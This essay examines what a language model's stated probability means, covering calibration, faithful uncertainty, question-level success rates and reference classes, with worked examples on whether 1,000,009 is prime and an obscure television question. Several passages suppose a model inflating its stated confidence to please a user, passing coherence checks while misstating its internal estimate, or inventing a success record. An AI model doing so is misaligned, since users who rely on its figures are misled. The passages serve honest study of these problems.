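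Garrabrant and colleagues call their program "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It shows that a rational reasoner can assign intermediate probabilities to theorems, which the standard axioms seemed to rule out. But its standard of rationality applies to an endless series of probabilities, and a person who asks about 1,000,009 today sees only one of them.

### Three meanings of a model's 30 per cent

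Suppose a language model says there is a 30 per cent probability that 1,000,009 is prime. This could be any of the following:

- The frequency of one of its own answers. If someone asks it the question 100 times, about 30 of its answers are "prime".
- The frequency of primes among similar numbers, such as those that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide.
- The credence of a reasoner with limited time, which has made a few checks and would change its mind if it made more.

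Anyone can test the first by repeating the question, without knowing any arithmetic. Testing the second means counting primes in some class. The third depends on what the reasoner has already worked out, so 30 per cent may be sensible after four checks but not after 62. (Whether a model has credences at all is disputed, but one can still ask whether its figure would suit a reasoner with the same evidence.)

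The agreement among a model's answers, the frequency of primes among similar numbers and the correct answer for one number can differ widely. Suppose a model usually tests only the 25 primes below 100 and answers "prime" if none of them divides the number. Near a million, about 60 per cent of the numbers that pass this test are prime, so "prime" is the better guess. Once in 100 attempts, on average, the model continues until it finds a factor or proves that there is none. In 100 separate attempts at 1,000,009, it might answer "prime" 99 times and "not prime" once. Its answers would then agree 99 per cent of the time, although only about 60 per cent of similar numbers are prime and 1,000,009 is not one of them.

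More attempts won't correct this. From 99 "prime" answers out of 100, one can infer with 95 per cent confidence that the model says "prime" between about 94.6 and 99.97 per cent of the time. Another 10,000 attempts would only give a more precise estimate of how often it says "prime".

The 99 attempts that answered "prime" all made the same check and got the same result, so together they support odds of 3 to 2 in favour of "prime", just as one of them would. If all 100 attempts had been independent and each had been right 60 per cent of the time, a vote of 99 to 1 would have turned even odds into odds of $1.5^{98}$, or about 180 million billion to 1. The remaining attempt gave the factorisation 293 × 3,413 = 1,000,009, which a reader can confirm with one multiplication, and this outweighs all the others.

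How often a model gives a particular answer also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. If the answer is a single token, and "prime" has a probability of 0.3 at the normal temperature of 1, then with the same number and the same model knowledge, that probability falls to 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.25.

### Why sampled answers are sometimes calibrated

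There is some reason to expect that, over many questions, how often a model gives an answer will match how often such answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning, call this match semantic calibration, and propose an explanation for it in base models.

Base models learn by predicting text, with a penalty of $-\ln p$ when they gave probability $p$ to what came next. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on many two-option questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them. Its average penalty is 0.696. Lowering that probability to 0.6 whenever it is 0.7 would cut the penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They then argue that a trained model shouldn't have such easy improvements left. This is an assumption, which they support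 with weaker theorems and experiments.

The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. To make "Paris" less likely, for instance, it has to change the probabilities of its first words. A model that answers in a word or a sentence may be able to do this. When it reasons at length first, its answer may depend on steps it hasn't taken yet, such as trying 293. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would lose their calibration when they reasoned step by step. They also predicted that calibration would be damaged by further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers instead of training the model to predict text. Their tests of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on four sets of questions supported both predictions.

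Suppose a base model that answers in one word says "prime" 32 per cent of the time for every number near a million that isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Its most common answer, "not prime", has a confidence of 68 per cent and is right for 68 per cent of those numbers. The model is semantically calibrated on these numbers because its confidence matches its accuracy across them, and nothing in its training pushes it to treat 1,000,009 differently from the others. If its samples do follow the frequency in a class, they also inherit the reference class problem.

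### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also try to predict its success rate over repeated attempts at one question. *Position* (August 2026) proposes comparing the model's stated confidence with that rate, and calls this question-conditioned calibration. The model has to state its confidence before it answers. For the model that finds the factor once in 100 attempts, the correct figure is 0.01. *Position* reports no experiment of its own on this.

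A model's success rate on a question can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even when the answer is a theorem, because the model's attempts vary. Measuring that rate takes many attempts. If it is near 30 per cent, 100 attempts leave a margin of error of about 9 points. Measuring it also requires knowing the correct answer, so a user who doesn't know whether 1,000,009 is prime can't do this.

The success rate applies before the model starts work and stops being the best guide once there is an answer to examine. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train models to state confidence at both points. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the written reasoning, $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is right, the two quantities are

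$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

During training, the model attempts each question several times. Its reward falls as the squared error of either confidence grows. The earlier confidence is compared with the success rate across those attempts, and the later confidence with the result of its own attempt. The model also gets a reward for right answers, because otherwise it could get a perfect calibration score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

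Finlay and colleagues compared this method with ones that ask for a single confidence, using the same training procedure for all. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method's expected calibration error on a set of mathematics problems was 52.5 per cent lower than the best rival's, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it again had the lowest calibration error on those problems, but its Brier score was only competitive. The method also had the best calibration error and Brier score on two sets of questions unlike the training problems, though not on SimpleQA. These results support asking twice, but they are averages over many questions, and a model can't necessarily learn each question's success rate.

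When the model that usually stops at 100 is asked about the numbers near a million that pass its usual test, its success rate is 1 on the 60 per cent that are prime and 0.01 on the other 40 per cent. If it can't tell these numbers apart before it starts reasoning, the best confidence it can learn is the average, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, even though its reward is based on each question's own rate. It will therefore state 60 per cent for 1,000,009, although its success rate on that question is 1 per cent.

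After reasoning, a model can also base its confidence on what the attempt found. When an attempt ends with "no factor below 100, so prime", a well-trained model should again state about 60 per cent, because that is how often such attempts are right. When an attempt ends with 293 × 3,413, its confidence in "not prime" should be close to 100 per cent. For 1,000,009, that would mean 99 wrong answers at about 60 per cent and one right answer near 100 per cent. A majority vote would pick "prime", while choosing the answer with the highest confidence after reasoning would pick "not prime", which is correct.

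## Whether one stated confidence can be honest or dishonest

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which American television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The chatbot names a station and adds "70 per cent". The user later learns that the answer was wrong and wonders whether the number was honest. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the television question as an example of a simple question about an obscure fact. The chatbot's answer and its test record below are invented.

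### What one wrong answer proves

The user might suspect that the model gets only 40 per cent of such questions right, rather than 70 per cent. A wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 if the rate is 40 per cent and 0.3 if it is 70 per cent, so one wrong answer doubles the odds that she is correct. If she had given her suspicion a 10 per cent chance, she should now give it 18 per cent. Ten wrong answers to ten independent questions would multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, and raise the same 10 per cent to over 99.

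Even a model with a 40 per cent success rate gets ten questions in a row wrong only 6 times in 1,000. A more typical result is six wrong and four right. Each right answer favours 70 per cent over 40 per cent by a factor of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so this result favours 40 per cent by only 7 to 1. Reaching 100 to 1 takes about 24 questions on average. The questions also have to be independent, because ten wrong answers that all come from one mistaken belief about a television network are hardly better evidence than one wrong answer.

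Proof that the true rate is 40 per cent wouldn't show that a stated confidence of 70 per cent was dishonest, since people can be sincerely overconfident. An accurate number can also be dishonest. If the model's own estimate was 40 per cent and it stated 70 to please the user, it misreported its estimate even if 70 was the true rate. The best evidence of dishonesty would come from how the model produced the number, such as a hidden instruction never to state less than 70 per cent.

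### Matching the model's internal confidence

One standard of honesty is that the stated number matches the model's internal confidence. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty. They argue that it provides an "instance-level guarantee", unlike calibration, which is an average over many questions. If a model is internally confident but wrong, they call the error an "honest mistake".

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, describe how to score the match. For a response with $L$ sentences, the score is

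$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\text{dec}(s_l) - \text{conf}(s_l)\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{dec}(s_l)$ is how sure sentence $s_l$ sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\text{conf}(s_l)$ is the model's internal confidence in it. The score treats each sentence separately because a response can express confidence in one claim and doubt about another. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961".

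Another language model rates how sure each sentence sounds, and its ratings are close to people's. It gave sentences with "probably" an average of 0.68, compared with a median of 0.70 in a survey of people. To estimate internal confidence, Liu and Cohan ask the model the same question 20 more times, and a judge model decides whether each new response agrees with the original sentence. Agreement counts as 0, contradiction as 1 and an unclear case as 0.5, and the internal confidence is 1 minus the average. If 14 of the 20 new responses name the same television station as the original sentence and six name others, the internal confidence is 0.7, and "70 per cent" gets a perfect score of 1. If only eight name it and the rest name others, the internal confidence is 0.4 and the score is 0.7.

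Yona and colleagues are therefore right that their standard doesn't depend on other questions, but checking it takes many answers to the same question. The 0.7 is itself a frequency, and its reference class is repeated runs of one model with the same prompt and settings. Twenty runs measure it only roughly, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent. If the underlying rate were 0.7, a model that always stated it exactly would still score only about 0.92, because the share in 20 runs differs from that rate by 0.08 on average.

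Another problem is that the formula compares two different things. Yona and colleagues define how sure an answer sounds as the probability a reader would give to its being true, but they define internal confidence as how often the model avoids contradicting itself. Suppose the model names the same wrong television station in 14 of 20 attempts, and answers of this kind are right only 40 per cent of the time. Stating "70 per cent" gives the model a perfect score but misleads the user. Yona and colleagues would reply that an expression of confidence tells the user whether the model would give the same answer again. That is useful to know, but a user who reads "70 per cent" will probably take it as the chance that the station is correct.

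### Which internal confidence

The first standard also assumes that there is one internal confidence to match. Gani, Meskin and colleagues measured internal confidence in three ways in models that reason at length before they answer (*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). One measure restarts the reasoning at each step and counts how many of ten new continuations agree with the original. Another uses token probabilities, and the third combines these with the model's internal states.

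On graduate-level science questions, the three measures averaged 0.70, 0.67 and 0.86 for a model called QwQ-32B. A stated "70 per cent" would match the first two but not the third. The measures also differed across models and question sets in how they tracked the model's tone: how sure the reasoning sounded had an average correlation of 0.63 with the token measure but only 0.10 with agreement among continuations. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single internal uncertainty to put into words.

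Some of the disagreement may come from arbitrary choices of scale. The token measure has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and treat anything above 1 as 1. If they had divided by 10, an internal confidence of 0.70 would have been 0.56. A gap that depends on the divisor is weak evidence that a model is dishonest.

A change within one measure is easier to interpret. Gani and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained further on long examples of reasoning. On the science questions, the further-trained version's expressed confidence was 0.46 instead of 0.80, but its internal confidence was about 0.05 higher by both measures they used. Expressing more doubt without a drop in internal confidence also counts as unfaithful.

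### What the measurements found

Liu and Cohan allow that a model may use "probably" differently from people but consistently. For each such expression, they average the model's internal confidence across sentences containing it, then test how well that average predicts the model's internal confidence in new sentences with the same expression. They test 13 models on 11 sets of questions. The table gives the average error on new questions from the same set and from other sets. The last two columns show how similarly the model ranks its expressions across sets, first with unhedged sentences and then without them.

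| Model | Error, same set | Error, other sets | Rank correlation | Without unhedged sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 when the questions came from another set. An error of 0.26 is almost as large as the gap between 70 and 40 per cent. Most of the consistency in ranking came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, though the smallest model in the table is an exception. So a user who had learned what "probably" meant from one model on one subject couldn't safely apply that meaning to another subject.

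Researchers usually summarize faithfulness with a score that averages $F$ evenly over all levels of internal confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically get 0.5 to 0.7, and state that 0.5 means the model's tone is independent of its internal confidence. That is true of a model that always sounds certain. But a model that always says "70 per cent" would get

$$1 - \int_0^1 |0.7 - c|\,dc = 1 - \frac{0.7^2 + 0.3^2}{2} = 0.71,$$

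although its number is just as independent of its internal confidence. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model consults its internal state. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models on responses hedged to match their sampled confidence. Yona and colleagues warn that models could learn a shortcut instead, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare.

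The other May 2026 paper on linguistic confidence, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, uses "faithfulness" for something else, namely how little the truth would surprise a reader. Yeh and colleagues describe readers' impressions of a response by a beta distribution $S$ with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger sum $\alpha+\beta$ means that readers agree more. Once the outcome is known, they add 1 to $\alpha$ if the answer was right or to $\beta$ if it was wrong, which gives a new distribution $S^*$. The Faithfulness Divergence is

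$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot\text{KL}(S^* \,\|\, S),$$

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If "70 per cent" gives $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 3$, the divergence is 0.21 when the answer is right and 1.08 when it is wrong. The model's internal confidence plays no part in the calculation, so a wrong answer makes the same sincere number look less faithful.

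Yeh and colleagues don't present their measure as a proper scoring rule, and it would be a poor reward in training because a model trained to minimize it would learn to understate its confidence. If answers are right 70 per cent of the time and $\alpha+\beta$ is 10, the expected divergence is 0.47 for an impression of 70 per cent but 0.43 for an impression of 60 per cent.

They also propose a way of improving the wording of answers. They sample 20 answers to each question, correct the resulting confidence using known answers to the first 30 per cent of the question set, and have a model rewrite the answer with suitable hedges. With agreement among the samples as the signal, the average divergence fell by 22 per cent on MMLU and 66 per cent on both a reading comprehension test and TruthfulQA. Calibration errors fell by 50, 59 and 45 per cent. (The readers were three language models, whose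 ratings had a correlation of about 0.85 with people's on a separate test.)

### Calibration on a named class

Under a second standard, "70 per cent" is honest if it comes from a method that is calibrated on a named class of questions. Yeh and colleagues' correction aims to meet this standard, which is close to Höltgen's view of probabilities as the outputs of methods. The standard applies to a single number only through the method that produced it. Anyone with enough questions from the class and their correct answers can check whether the method is calibrated.

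Suppose a model states 70 per cent confidence in each of its answers to 1,000 factual questions and gets 700 right, but only 20 of the 50 about television. Its stated confidence is calibrated for factual questions as a whole, but badly misleading for those about television, where it is right only 40 per cent of the time. Yona and colleagues describe a less extreme case, a simulation with nearly perfect calibration and a 25 per cent error rate. To reduce the errors to 5 per cent, the model would have to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers, because many right and wrong answers had similar confidence.

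Someone also has to choose the class of answers before seeing which are right. A model that states 90 per cent confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 700 right is overconfident, but it would look calibrated on a class made up of the 700 right answers and 78 of the wrong ones.

### Surviving every test the data allow

A stricter standard requires the 70 per cent to hold in every smaller group that the available data can test. Under this standard, the television questions count against the model, because a method with a true success rate of 70 per cent would get 20 or fewer out of 50 right less than one time in 10,000. The choice of groups can depend only on information available before anyone checks the answers, since, as Lily Hu argued, no imperfect score is calibrated on the group of cases it gets wrong.

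Whether a stated confidence passes an audit depends on how much data there is. Suppose the true rate in some group is 40 per cent and the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With 20 questions from the group, she has an 87 per cent chance of detecting that the stated confidence doesn't match the true rate, but with five questions she has only a 34 per cent chance. If she tests 100 groups of 20 questions and keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, her chance of detecting the mismatch in this group falls to 25 per cent.

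The user's 70 per cent could therefore pass even if the model is right on only 40 per cent of questions about Canadian television series. Two right answers out of five such questions wouldn't be enough evidence to reject it. A company that never tests its model on television questions would pass even more easily. For one question, passing means only that nobody has found a group containing it where 70 per cent clearly fails, so a reader also needs to know which groups were large enough to test.

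### Agreement with the model's other answers

A fourth standard is coherence, which the user could check before learning the truth by asking the chatbot related questions. Suppose it gives 70 per cent to one station, 50 per cent to another and 40 per cent to a third. The series can have first appeared on only one station, so these should add up to at most 100 per cent, and at least one of them is too high. Asking the same question in different words can reveal similar conflicts. These tests compare several numbers, so one number can't pass or fail by itself.

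Incoherent numbers aren't necessarily dishonest, since people often give probabilities that don't add up without meaning to deceive anyone. A dishonest model can also easily pass a test of coherence. If its internal confidence in the station it names is 40 per cent, it can state 70 per cent for that station and 30 per cent for all the others together, and give the same numbers however the question is worded.

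Meeting all four standards doesn't guarantee an accurate number either. The model might name the same wrong station in 14 of 20 attempts, be calibrated on factual questions, pass every test on groups with enough data and give coherent answers to related questions. It could still answer only 40 per cent of questions about Canadian series correctly.

### Whether sincerity requires a reference class

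Someone who says she is 70 per cent sure that she locked her front door can be sincere without thinking of any class of similar cases. She is reporting her credence, or degree of belief, and the report is true if she has that credence. On this view, the chatbot can also sincerely state 70 per cent confidence without a reference class, but it must have a credence to report.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They find it at least plausible that models have credences, but the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have them, the usual experiments may not measure them correctly, in which case most claims about particular credences would be false. So if a test finds an internal confidence of 40 per cent behind a stated 70, the mismatch could be due to a fault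 in the test rather than an insincere report.

The opposing view is that a stated confidence of 70 per cent has no definite meaning without a reference class. Either outcome is compatible with it, so the advisor can't be wrong about the single case and, on this view, hasn't made a claim about it.

This objection goes too far, because the woman's report about her door has a definite meaning even though one look at the lock can't refute it. It commits her to accepting certain bets, and to going back to check the door if leaving it unlocked would be serious enough. But the objection is right that the user needs more than sincerity. The user asked about a television station, not about the chatbot's state of mind, and a sincere credence helps her only if there is some reason to think that such credences are usually accurate. Hájek similarly complained that permissive subjectivism avoids the reference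 class problem but gives little guidance on what to believe.

A stated confidence can therefore be sincere without referring to a class of questions, but it then gives the user very little to rely on. If models turn out to have no credences, a stated confidence can't sincerely express one, and the number would need some other meaning. The most obvious candidate is the model's success rate on a named class of questions.

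### Stating the class with the number

One proposal is for the model to state that class, its size and the success rate in it. Instead of "70 per cent", the chatbot could say that it got 20 of 50 test questions about television right. The user can judge from the size how precise the rate is. With 20 out of 50, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent, while with 700 out of 1,000, the range narrows to 67 to 73 per cent.

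The main advantage of stating the chatbot's record is that the statement can be false even when it concerns a single answer. If the record shows 20 right out of 50 and the chatbot claims 35, anyone with access to the record can prove the claim false without asking another question. That wouldn't prove an intention to deceive, but it would give the user a clear reason to complain, which the wrong answer alone did not. Stating the record also helps if someone repeats the figure, since people easily mistake a number without its conditions for a fact about one case, as happened with Jolie's 87 per cent.

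The chatbot should take the figures from a stored record of tests. If it generates them like any other text, it could invent a plausible class and rate. The record also has to cover the current version of the model, with the same tools and instructions, and the test questions should resemble what users ask. A rate measured on multiple-choice questions is of little use for judging a free-text answer.

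A success rate for the whole class can also discard useful information. The model may be right nearly every time its repeated answers to a television question agree, and hardly ever when they differ. It would then be better to report the rate among television questions with a similar level of agreement, though that rate would be less precise because it is based on fewer questions.

A company could also abuse the choice of class. Suppose it divides its test into 20 classes of 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 70 per cent in all of them. By luck alone, the best class will typically show about 82 per cent, and the company could choose its classes so that this one covers the questions it most wants to advertise. It could avoid this by fixing the classes before the test and showing the results for every class that contains the user's question. She would then see 700 correct out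 of 1,000 for factual questions and 20 out of 50 for television, and would still have to decide which to rely on.
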